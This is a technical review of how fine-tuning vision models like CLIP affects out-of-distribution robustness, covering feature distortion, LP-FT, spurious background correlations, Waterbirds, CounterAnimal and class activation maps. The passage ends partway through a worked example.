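Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned models on six datasets and tested them on ten OOD datasets. They used a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50 networks with several kinds of pre-training for the rest. The table includes a third method, LP-FT, which applies linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole model.

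| Fine-tuning data and OOD test | Vanilla fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 (new images, collected in nearly the same way) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 (30 broad classes, tested on new subtypes) | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 (17 animal classes, tested on new subtypes) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
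| DomainNet (sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW (North America, tested on Africa and Europe) | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet, average of V2, R, Sketch and A | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| **Average OOD accuracy, ten tests** | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| **Average ID accuracy, six datasets** | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Linear probing beat standard fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which were designed to reproduce the original data as closely as possible.

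Without DomainNet, the average advantage of linear probing shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0. Linear probing also did better than fine-tuning on DomainNet's ID images, at 89.4% against 84.5%, so this dataset doesn't show a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set, with around 20,000 images, may be too small for fine-tuning to do well.

If overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training images, caused this pattern, stopping earlier should close the gap. But when Kumar and colleagues chose the settings, including the stopping point, by OOD accuracy, linear probing still led by 5.8 points on average. Results varied by dataset. On STL the gap shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and on FMoW fine-tuning came out ahead. In the linear model with good features, no stopping point helps, but in deep networks this is true only of some datasets.

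### Training the head first

LP-FT follows from the role of the starting head in the theorem. In the worked example, linear probing would bring the head to √2. The training error would then be zero, so fine-tuning would change no weights and the model would remain x₁ + x₂.

Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT keeps OOD error low when the pre-trained features are perfect, but linear probing alone would be enough in that case. They could not prove the same for imperfect features, so the support for using LP-FT in practice comes from experiments.

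LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on both ID and OOD data. It took about as much computation as vanilla fine-tuning, because training only the head first adds little. However, it did not always match linear probing on OOD data. With a CLIP ViT-B/16 on Living-17, OOD accuracy was 81.5% for vanilla fine-tuning, 86.1% for LP-FT and 87.6% for linear probing.

Other ways of limiting changes to the encoder also helped. On Living-17 with the original ResNet-50, vanilla fine-tuning scored 77.7% on OOD images in this comparison. The score was 80.4% when the head was trained at ten times the encoder's learning rate, 80.0% with a penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights, and 82.6% with LP-FT. This fits the theory, since all three methods either weaken the training signal that changes the encoder or restrict how much it can change.

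Part of LP-FT's gain may come from a lower learning rate. Kumar and colleagues found, on ImageNet and the other datasets, that the learning rate with the best ID accuracy tended to be lower for LP-FT than for full fine-tuning. A model that starts with a good head can reach high ID accuracy with small steps, which also disturb the encoder less.

### How far the features moved

Feature distortion also implies that fine-tuning changes the features of ID images more than those of OOD images. To check this, Kumar and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between each image's features before and after training. The table gives the average distances, multiplied by 100.

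| Dataset | Vanilla, ID images | Vanilla, OOD images | LP-FT, ID images | LP-FT, OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

(The DomainNet model came from CLIP and the others did not, so distances in different rows may be on different scales.)

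Vanilla fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution (ID) images further than those of out-of-distribution images on every dataset except FMoW. Linear probing before fine-tuning (LP-FT) moved the ID features about 9 times less than vanilla fine-tuning on FMoW, 17 times less on Living-17, and by a much larger factor on the other two datasets. This is strong evidence that starting with a good head reduces how much fine-tuning changes the encoder.

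The evidence that fine-tuning changes the features of ID images more than those of OOD images is weaker. In the linear model, features in directions absent from the training data do not move. In the real networks, the features of OOD images moved 77% to 89% as far as those of ID images on the three datasets that fit the prediction. Almost any training method would probably change the features of images like its training data somewhat more. The average distance also does not show whether the change did harm, because features can move far and still separate the classes.

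### When fine-tuning does better

The theorem applies when the pre-trained features are good and the OOD data differ greatly from the training data. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when each condition fails.

To test the quality of the features, they compared two versions of MoCo, a method that pre-trains an encoder on images without labels. The older version was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. On Living-17, it reversed the OOD ranking:

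| Pre-trained encoder | Fine-tuning, ID | Fine-tuning, OOD | Linear probing, ID | Linear probing, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 (better features) | 97.1% | 77.8% | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| MoCo-v1 (worse features) | 96% | 71% | 92% | 66% |

With worse pre-trained features, OOD accuracy fell 16 points for linear probing and 7 for fine-tuning. Linear probing freezes the encoder, so it can't improve poor features. This may also explain why vanilla fine-tuning improves OOD scores on wildlife and satellite images, for which CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is low.

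Fine-tuning beat linear probing by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small. The images are so similar to CIFAR-10's that any improvement in the features carries over.

A developer can estimate feature quality in advance, for example from the ID accuracy of a linear probe, but the size of the shift is harder to predict. This makes LP-FT attractive, because it had the best OOD accuracy both on CIFAR-10.1, where fine-tuning beats linear probing, and on STL and DomainNet, where linear probing beats fine-tuning.

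### Larger pre-training datasets

If fine-tuning harms good features most, models with more pre-training may have more to lose. To study this, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark) in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Five of its eight ImageNet variants are the usual shifted sets. The other three are software-altered versions of ImageNet validation photographs, with one set turned into cartoons, one turned into drawings, and one degraded with noise, blur and similar defects.

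The researchers fine-tune a model on one of the eight sets, test it on the other seven, and repeat this until each set has served once as training data. The robustness improvement from fine-tuning on set i is

RIᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − A₀ⱼ), summed over all sets j other than i.

Here n is 8, Aᵢⱼ is accuracy on set j after fine-tuning on set i, and A₀ⱼ is accuracy on set j before fine-tuning. The mRI is the mean over the eight choices of i. An mRI of −10 means fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other sets by 10 points on average.

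The table shows results for vanilla fine-tuning of four ViT-B/16 models. All four had already been trained on ImageNet's labels, during or after pre-training, so they started with a working classification head. The average accuracy after fine-tuning equals the average before it plus the mRI.

| Pre-training data | Approximate size | Average before | mRI | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million images | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
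| ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled set | 14 million images | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's image-text pairs (CLIP) | 400 million pairs | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B, a public image-text set (CLIP) | 2 billion pairs | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The two CLIP models were the most accurate before fine-tuning and the least accurate after it. They were also trained differently from the other two models, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of dataset size. A comparison among CLIP ViT-B/32 models comes closer to isolating it. The mRI was −7.3 for the model pre-trained on 100 million LAION pairs, −23.8 for the one pre-trained on 400 million and −33.0 for the one pre-trained on 2 billion.

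These losses depend heavily on the training settings. Hwang and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. Papers on robust fine-tuning of CLIP more often use AdamW, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, with a learning rate around 0.00001. When Hwang and colleagues switched to those settings, the mRI of the LAION-2B model improved from −38.1 to −4.8, and the model still fitted its fine-tuning data almost perfectly.

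With AdamW, the two CLIP models still lost the most accuracy, but the ranking by final accuracy changed. The LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points and ended at 56.7%, while the models in that test pre-trained only on ImageNet reached at most 55.6%. So the paper's title is right that large pre-training datasets do not guarantee robustness after fine-tuning, but the largest datasets gave the worst models only in the harsher settings.

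Several further tests narrow down the cause:

- **Style of the images.** Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set did similar damage. The LAION-2B model lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R, so the cartoons and sketches in the benchmark are not to blame.
- **Overfitting.** The two CLIP models learned the fine-tuning data more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model, yet they lost robustness early in training.
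- **Amount of fine-tuning data.** A LAION-2B model lost more accuracy, on ImageNet as well as on the shifted sets, when it trained on fewer ImageNet images per class. Most sets in the benchmark are far smaller than ImageNet's training set.
- **A single layer.** The features changed most sharply at one layer in the middle of the network. Freezing that layer made the mRI worse, at −50.1.

Linear probing of the LAION-2B model gave an mRI of −2.0, so nearly all the damage from fine-tuning came from changes to the encoder. LP-FT gave −37.1, hardly better than vanilla fine-tuning. These models already had a good ImageNet head, which left less for the first stage of LP-FT to improve. Large changes to the encoder can apparently cause a severe loss of robustness even when fine-tuning starts with a good head, and the linear theory of feature distortion does not explain why.

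Newer encoders have the same weakness. SigLIP (2023) and SigLIP 2 (2025), image-text models pre-trained with a different loss from CLIP's, had mRIs of −21.3 and −25.7 under the harsher settings. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional network pre-trained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points, while a ViT-B/16 lost 37.4.

ImageNet-RIB probably makes fine-tuning look somewhat less harmful than it is, because some of its datasets overlap. Its cartoons, drawings and corrupted photographs come from the same ImageNet validation images, so a model fine-tuned on one of these sets has already trained on versions of the images in the other two. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also share some images.

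### Fine-tuning for robustness in pathology

Fine-tuning can also make an encoder less sensitive to a shift when it is designed to do so. Hospitals stain tissue samples with different chemicals and digitise them with different scanners, and both affect the features that an encoder computes. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned ten encoders that had been pre-trained on large collections of tissue images. It measured robustness with an index of how far images with similar features share the same biology, such as a cancer type, rather than the same medical centre. The index rose for all ten encoders, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87.

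The difference comes from the training objective. Vanilla fine-tuning rewards any feature that helps predict the training labels. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer samples, the model can use the colour of that hospital's stain to predict cancer. Filiot and colleagues trained each encoder without labels to produce features that do not depend on the scanner or the stain, though they have not published the exact loss.

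After fine-tuning, the features of one of the encoders, Phikon-v2, clustered by the presence of cancer instead of by medical centre. Filiot and colleagues clustered its features for lymph-node images from five Dutch medical centres and scored how well the clusters matched each grouping, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Fine-tuning lowered the score for medical centre from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the score for cancer from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

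The encoders also remained useful for other work. On 63 tasks that use whole tissue slides, such as predicting mutations or survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten encoders improved. But one encoder did slightly worse on a set of tests with small image tiles, and another did slightly worse at predicting gene activity.

This result is compatible with the findings on CLIP, because the method and the measure are different. The robustness index describes which images have similar features, and Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly measure task accuracy at a new hospital. They also knew in advance which shift they wanted to remove, whereas someone who fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet usually doesn't know whether later images will be sketches, show objects from odd viewpoints, or differ in some other way.

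### Adapting to one shift and meeting another

Training against a known shift can reduce robustness to others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLA-Retain* on five models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The models' vision modules include recent encoders such as SigLIP, DINOv2 and those of the Qwen models. The researchers tuned only the vision module, using images either from new camera positions or with sensor noise. They compared each model before and after tuning on 10,030 trials covering seven kinds of change, including lighting, background, object layout and the wording of the instructions.

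Tuning usually helped with the intended change, but success on the other six kinds fell on average in 8 of the 10 combinations of model and training data. These are the results for new camera positions:

| Model | Success with new camera positions, before | After | Average change on the other six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% | 94.5% | +1.4 points |
| π0.5 | 70.7% | 92.7% | −0.3 points |
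| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% | 83.4% | −5.2 points |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% | 34.7% | −10.1 points |
| X-VLA | 19.6% | 89.0% | −4.6 points |

A large gain on the intended change did not predict a large loss elsewhere. X-VLA gained 69.4 points and lost 4.6, while InternVLA-A1.5 gained 2.6 and lost 5.2. Success with reworded instructions fell in 9 of the 10 combinations, although the tuning changed only the vision module. The rest of each model had learned to work with the old visual features, so changing them could affect any task.

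This setup differs from the one in the feature-distortion theorem, where the head and encoder are updated together, and success at controlling a robot is a different measure from accuracy at classifying images. But in both cases, training on data from one condition changed features that the model also needed in other conditions.

When Xu and colleagues trained on five of the seven kinds of change at once, all five models had a higher overall gain than with either narrow dataset, but each still got worse on at least one kind of change.

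## Do spurious correlations explain the loss?

Xiao and colleagues trace the loss of robustness to training data in which objects and backgrounds are correlated in ways that do not hold elsewhere. Vanilla fine-tuning lowers the training loss by using backgrounds as evidence, so the model makes more mistakes when they change. The evidence only partly supports this explanation. Backgrounds affect CLIP's predictions even before fine-tuning, and one of the largest losses of robustness is on artworks, where the background is not the main difference from the training images.

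### A causal model of images

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and the content of an image that holds in the training data but not in general. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention two examples from ImageNet. Most images labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most images of the tench, a fish, show an angler holding it.

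Xiao and colleagues explain spurious correlations with a structural causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their main example is a dataset in which every red admiral butterfly sits on a flower.

| Variable | Meaning | Possible value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Hidden confounder, a cause that affects both setting and object | When and where the photographer went out |
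| D | Domain, or setting | A meadow in bloom |
| S | Class of the object | Red admiral |
| H_d | Non-semantic part of the image, which shows the setting | The flower |
| H_s | Semantic part of the image, which shows the object | The butterfly |
| X | The finished image | The photograph |

The flower (H_d) is in the picture because the setting was a meadow (D), and the setting was a meadow because of when and where the photographer went out (C). The same outing determined which species were flying (S), and therefore which butterfly appears in the picture (H_s). So the flower carries information about the species, although neither causes the other. In symbols, the path is

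H_d ← D ← C → S → H_s.

On another outing, C would be different and the link between flower and species might disappear. A red admiral would still look like a red admiral, so a classifier that used only H_s would keep working. Xiao and colleagues assume this diagram of how images arise and do not estimate it from data.

This account also explains why ID accuracy can rise while OOD accuracy falls. The background is useful evidence on familiar images. When Kirichenko and colleagues made an ImageNet model rely less on backgrounds, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell slightly.

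### Counterfactual images

In a causal model, a counterfactual describes how a particular image would have looked if one thing had been different. Constructing it means keeping the image's unobserved causes u fixed, changing one variable and working out the consequences. For example, changing the setting D to d′ gives x_{D=d′}(u), which might show the same red admiral in the same pose on bare soil. A photograph of another red admiral on soil would not be equivalent, because the insect, pose and light would also differ.

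Nobody can retake the original photograph with a different object or setting, so Xiao and colleagues approximate the counterfactual by replacing part of either the object or the setting with other content. A counterfactual image here is a training image edited so that the object and its surroundings no longer go together as they did in the data.

An example with invented numbers shows why both kinds of edit are useful. Suppose a classifier has to separate red admirals, always on flowers, from another species, always on soil. It adds a score for the object to a score for the background, and a positive total means "red admiral". (Kirichenko and colleagues found that real networks trained on one bird dataset come close to adding scores in this way.)

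| Image | Model that uses only the object | Model that also uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Red admiral on a flower | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Red admiral on soil | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Flower, with the butterfly replaced by neutral content | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Both models classify the original picture correctly. If the totals are log odds, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.13 for the first model and 0.007 for the second, so vanilla fine-tuning favours using the flower. When the background is replaced, only the first model gets the species right. When the butterfly is replaced, the second model still predicts "red admiral" because of the flower, while the first has no evidence either way.

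Xiao and colleagues assume that the original CLIP behaves like the first model and that vanilla fine-tuning produces the second. If so, training the fine-tuned model to match the original on edited images should make it rely less on the background.

### Comparison with feature distortion

Both explanations predict that fine-tuning can raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, and both suggest keeping the model close to its original features. But a spurious correlation requires a misleading cue, such as a background that varies with the class, and feature distortion doesn't. In Kumar and colleagues' two-number example, x₂ was always zero in training, so it could not have been correlated with the label.

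They also differ on what happens when the encoder is frozen. In the feature-distortion theory, linear probing is safe if the pre-trained features are good. In the spurious-correlation explanation, a new head can still learn to give the background too much weight if those features describe it. Training an ImageNet head on a frozen CLIP encoder significantly lowered effective robustness to cues such as typical backgrounds in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which supports the second prediction. But this effect can explain only a small part of the loss on the five usual test sets, where linear probing lowered the accuracy of Wortsman and colleagues' largest CLIP model far less than vanilla fine-tuning did.

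If reliance on backgrounds explains the loss, fine-tuning should do the most harm on ObjectNet, which deliberately puts objects in new surroundings, and less on sketches, which often have little background to mislead the model. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment with CLIP ViT-B/32, vanilla fine-tuning did lower accuracy more on ObjectNet (5.0 points) than on ImageNet-Sketch (2.5 points). But accuracy fell by 12.3 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions, and by 11.4 points on ImageNet-A. Kirichenko and colleagues found that making an ImageNet model less reliant on backgrounds helped only a little on ImageNet-R, and they describe its shift as "not primarily background-based".

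The causal account fits artistic style poorly. H_d includes style, since it covers everything in the image that does not define the object, but nearly all ImageNet pictures are photographs, so style is almost uncorrelated with class. Texture is a better candidate, because fur or scales can identify an animal in a photograph and be missing from a cartoon of it. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures and copies with altered textures, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 23.8% to 27.2%. But texture is part of the object, so replacing the background would not break this correlation.

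*Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) points to forgetting instead. Zero-shot CLIP could tell paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches apart with 82.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on class labels, accuracy fell to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The test matches images with text descriptions, so the fine-tuned features may still contain information about style in a form that no longer matches the text. Even so, greater reliance on context does not easily explain the drop.

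### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a standard test of background reliance. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto separate pictures of land or water. The task is to decide whether each bird is a landbird or a waterbird. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the sizes of the four groups in the training data:

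| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird and background match in 95% of these images. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set but wrong on every image in the two small groups, so its worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among the four groups) would be 0%.

A model that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of the dataset in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images and 94% when the same birds were on a plain grey background. For a model trained on the standard training set, retraining only the last layer on a small sample with equal numbers from each group raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, so much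 of the problem was in how that layer weighted the features.

### Does the original CLIP ignore the background?

Zero-shot models have not trained on Waterbirds, so they could not learn its particular correlation. Roder and Schweighofer nevertheless measured a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for a large CLIP model, ViT-bigG/14. Guessing would give 50%, so the backgrounds were misleading it. SAM 3, a recent model for outlining objects, scored 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background, but its performance dropped significantly without that instruction.

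Other measurements of CLIP vary widely. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports 25.9%. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports lowest group accuracies from 34.6% to 52.5% for four CLIP models. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for waterbirds on land. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6% for CLIP ViT-L/14.

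Model size can't explain this range, because Roder and Schweighofer's CLIP model is larger than Rubinstein and colleagues'. The class names may matter more. Roder and Schweighofer used only the names "landbird" and "waterbird", and the text vector for "waterbird" may match any picture of water. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) found that adding background words such as "ocean" to the class descriptions raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy, while adding an unhelpful word such as "bird" lowered it. In *PerceptionCLIP* (2023), naming an image's actual background in the text also made CLIP rely more on the object. A Waterbirds score therefore depends on the wording of the class descriptions as well as the image encoder.

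Still, background effects may explain some of the errors that remain at the highest of these scores. When Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the bird and put it on a grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. They used the correct label to choose which cut-out was the bird, so this is a diagnostic test, not a usable classifier. When they chose the cut-out without the label, accuracy was 86.8%.

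The effect also depends on the task. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP correctly classified only about 42% of pictures of spiders on a beach when the alternative was "crab". But in six tests with generated pictures of four dog breeds in varied settings, Roder and Schweighofer measured worst-group accuracies between 79.6% and 92.4%. They suggest that dogs are common in CLIP's training data and that these breeds have no strong link with particular backgrounds.

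### Does fine-tuning increase background reliance?

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds without training on any Waterbirds images. If fine-tuning made the model less robust by making it rely more on backgrounds, worst-group accuracy should have fallen, but it went from 25.9% to 27.1% after vanilla fine-tuning. In the same paper, vanilla fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.7% to 71.3%. Accuracy on renditions therefore fell without any sign on Waterbirds that fine-tuning had increased reliance on backgrounds.

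Another recipe, FLYP, fine-tunes with CLIP's original image-text loss. It lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.5%, which fits the causal account better. These changes are small and come from one artificial dataset, and a model may learn from ImageNet to use backgrounds that Waterbirds does not test.

Kim and colleagues' own method, StarFT, raised worst-group accuracy to 40.2%. It adds misleading words to the captions, such as "on the beach", and penalises the model if its matches between images and these captions move away from the original CLIP's. A breakdown of the gain on four shifted ImageNet sets shows how much the choice of words mattered:

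| Version | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| FLYP, no penalty | 60.6% |
| Penalty with ordinary captions | 63.2% |
| Penalty with random words added | 63.8% |
| Penalty with background words added | 64.2% |

Keeping the model close to the original on ordinary captions accounts for 2.6 points of the 3.6-point gain, and replacing random words with background words accounts for 0.4. In the final version of StarFT, words about texture or image quality gave 64.7%, slightly more than the 64.4% with background words. The gain on these sets is therefore weak evidence about the role of backgrounds in particular.

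### CounterAnimal and its critics

Waterbirds consists of composites, so a model might fail on it for reasons that don't apply to real photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, instead collected real animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 model on the photographs and kept the classes whose accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes and about 13,100 photographs. For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

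| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's pairs | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, a filtered dataset | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
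| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Larger CLIP models and better-filtered data reduced the drop, but more data alone did not. ImageNet models also did better than CLIP models of similar accuracy. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 were almost equal on the easy photographs, yet the ImageNet model was 4.7 points ahead on the hard ones.

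Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that CLIP's training loss does not prevent background reliance. Each class y is 1 or −1. The object feature has mean y and standard deviation σ_o. The background feature has mean μa and standard deviation σ_b, where a is also 1 or −1 and equals y in a share p of the training data. On images with a misleading background, where a ≠ y, the error rate is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), with

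κ = (σ_o² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ_o²)²σ_o² + (2μp − 1)²σ_b²].

Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. If σ_o = 1, σ_b = 0.5, μ = 2 and p is close to 1, then κ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least about 66%, which is worse than guessing. The theorem assumes linear encoders, a simplified loss and a strong background signal, so it shows that CLIP's training can produce this bias but doesn't show how large the bias is in practice.

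The comparison with ImageNet models is disputable because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs based on a CLIP model's failures. They did this deliberately, arguing that the usual test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet models. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Each test is likely to exaggerate the weakness of the kind of model used to build it. *From What to How* (2025), which draws partly on known ImageNet artefacts, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers.

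A more serious objection is that the hard photographs may be harder for other reasons. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by removing the backgrounds. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should have disappeared. For CLIP ViT-L/14 it fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, and for AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the object's outline as an extra input, from 17.0 to 15.2. (AlphaCLIP still received the background pixels, so the first test is cleaner.)

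Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimate an even smaller role for backgrounds. They hid groups of patches from CLIP ViT-B/16 to find which regions supported each prediction. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors came mainly from the background. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. This method probably misses cases in which the object narrows the choice to two species and the background decides between them.

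In their other experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 kinds of background each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and a drop of more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited pictures may account for some of the drop. The replies to CounterAnimal therefore lower the estimate of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds in that dataset, but they don't support the assumption that CLIP ignores backgrounds.

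### Learning from a biased teacher

In the masked-image method, the original CLIP is the teacher, and the fine-tuned model learns to reproduce the teacher's features on counterfactual images. In the butterfly example, suppose the teacher's background score is 1 instead of 0. Copying the teacher would improve a fine-tuned model with a background score of 3 by moving its score towards 1, but would not push it below 1. If the teacher's background score were 4, copying would make the fine-tuned model rely on the background more.

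Editing the images does not remove this problem, because the teacher also supplies the target for each edited image. If a flower influences the teacher's features, it influences the target too. Copying can therefore preserve the teacher's robustness but not add to it.

A fine-tuned model can still become more robust than its teacher if another part of its training helps. StarFT reaches 40.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 25.9% for the original CLIP, even though its penalty only keeps the model close to CLIP. The extra robustness probably came from combining that penalty with training on ImageNet's labels. Kirichenko and colleagues improved robustness on Waterbirds by retraining the last layer on examples in which the background no longer predicted the correct label.

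## How do class activation maps locate the object in an image?

A class activation map (CAM) scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to a class prediction. The masked-image method treats high-scoring patches as the object and the rest as context. On pictures of dogs, cats and birds, this only roughly separated the animal from its surroundings. The map also comes from the model being trained, so if the model relies on a flower to recognise a butterfly, the map may mark the flower as part of the object.

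### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the map for convolutional networks, the standard image models before vision transformers. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position in the image. The network sums each grid over all positions, multiplies the sum by a weight for the class, and adds up the results. If fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and wₖᶜ is its weight for class c, the class score is

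S_c = Σₖ wₖᶜ Σ_{x,y} fₖ(x, y).

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the score is also the sum over all positions of

M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y).

M_c is the class activation map. Its values add up to the class score, so each one is that position's contribution.

This example uses invented numbers for two feature maps on a 2-by-2 grid. One map responds to the wing pattern of a red admiral and the other to petals. Their weights for the class "red admiral" are 2 and 1.

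| Position | Wing pattern | Petals | CAM (2 × wings + 1 × petals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The class score is 12, and half of it comes from the top right corner.

To locate an object, Zhou and colleagues kept the positions with values above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They trained their networks on class labels alone, with no object locations. On ImageNet's localisation test, a network gets five guesses per image and succeeds if one has both the right class and an accurate box. Their best network failed on 37.1% of images, compared with 26.7% for a similar network trained with boxes.

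The maps often highlight the most distinctive part of an object rather than the whole object. The map for a hen highlighted the head, and the map for a barbell highlighted the plates.

### Relevance in a vision transformer

This calculation doesn't work for a vision transformer. The final classifier uses only the class token from the last layer, so the class score is not a weighted sum over positions that can be split up. Information from the patches reaches the class token through attention. In each layer, several attention heads compute how much each vector should take from every other vector. ViT-B/32 has 49 patches and one class token, so each head produces a 50-by-50 matrix of attention weights.

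The simplest approach is to use the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer, but this ignores the mixing in earlier layers. Rollout instead multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that rollout gives the same map for every class and doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

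Xiao and colleagues use a later method from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They still call the result a class activation map. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the model and record the attention matrix A of every head in every layer.
2. Compute the gradient ∇A, which measures how much the class score would change if each attention weight rose slightly.
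3. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. In symbols, Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺.
4. Start with a matrix R in which each vector is relevant only to itself (the identity matrix). Go through the layers from first to last, replacing R with R + ĀR each time.
5. Take the class token's row of R, drop its entry for the class token itself, and arrange the other 49 numbers in a 7-by-7 grid.

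Suppose that a layer has two heads and the image has only two patches. The class token's row might look like this:

| | Attention | Gradient | Product, with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, patch 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Head 1, patch 2 | 0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| Head 2, patch 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2, patch 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

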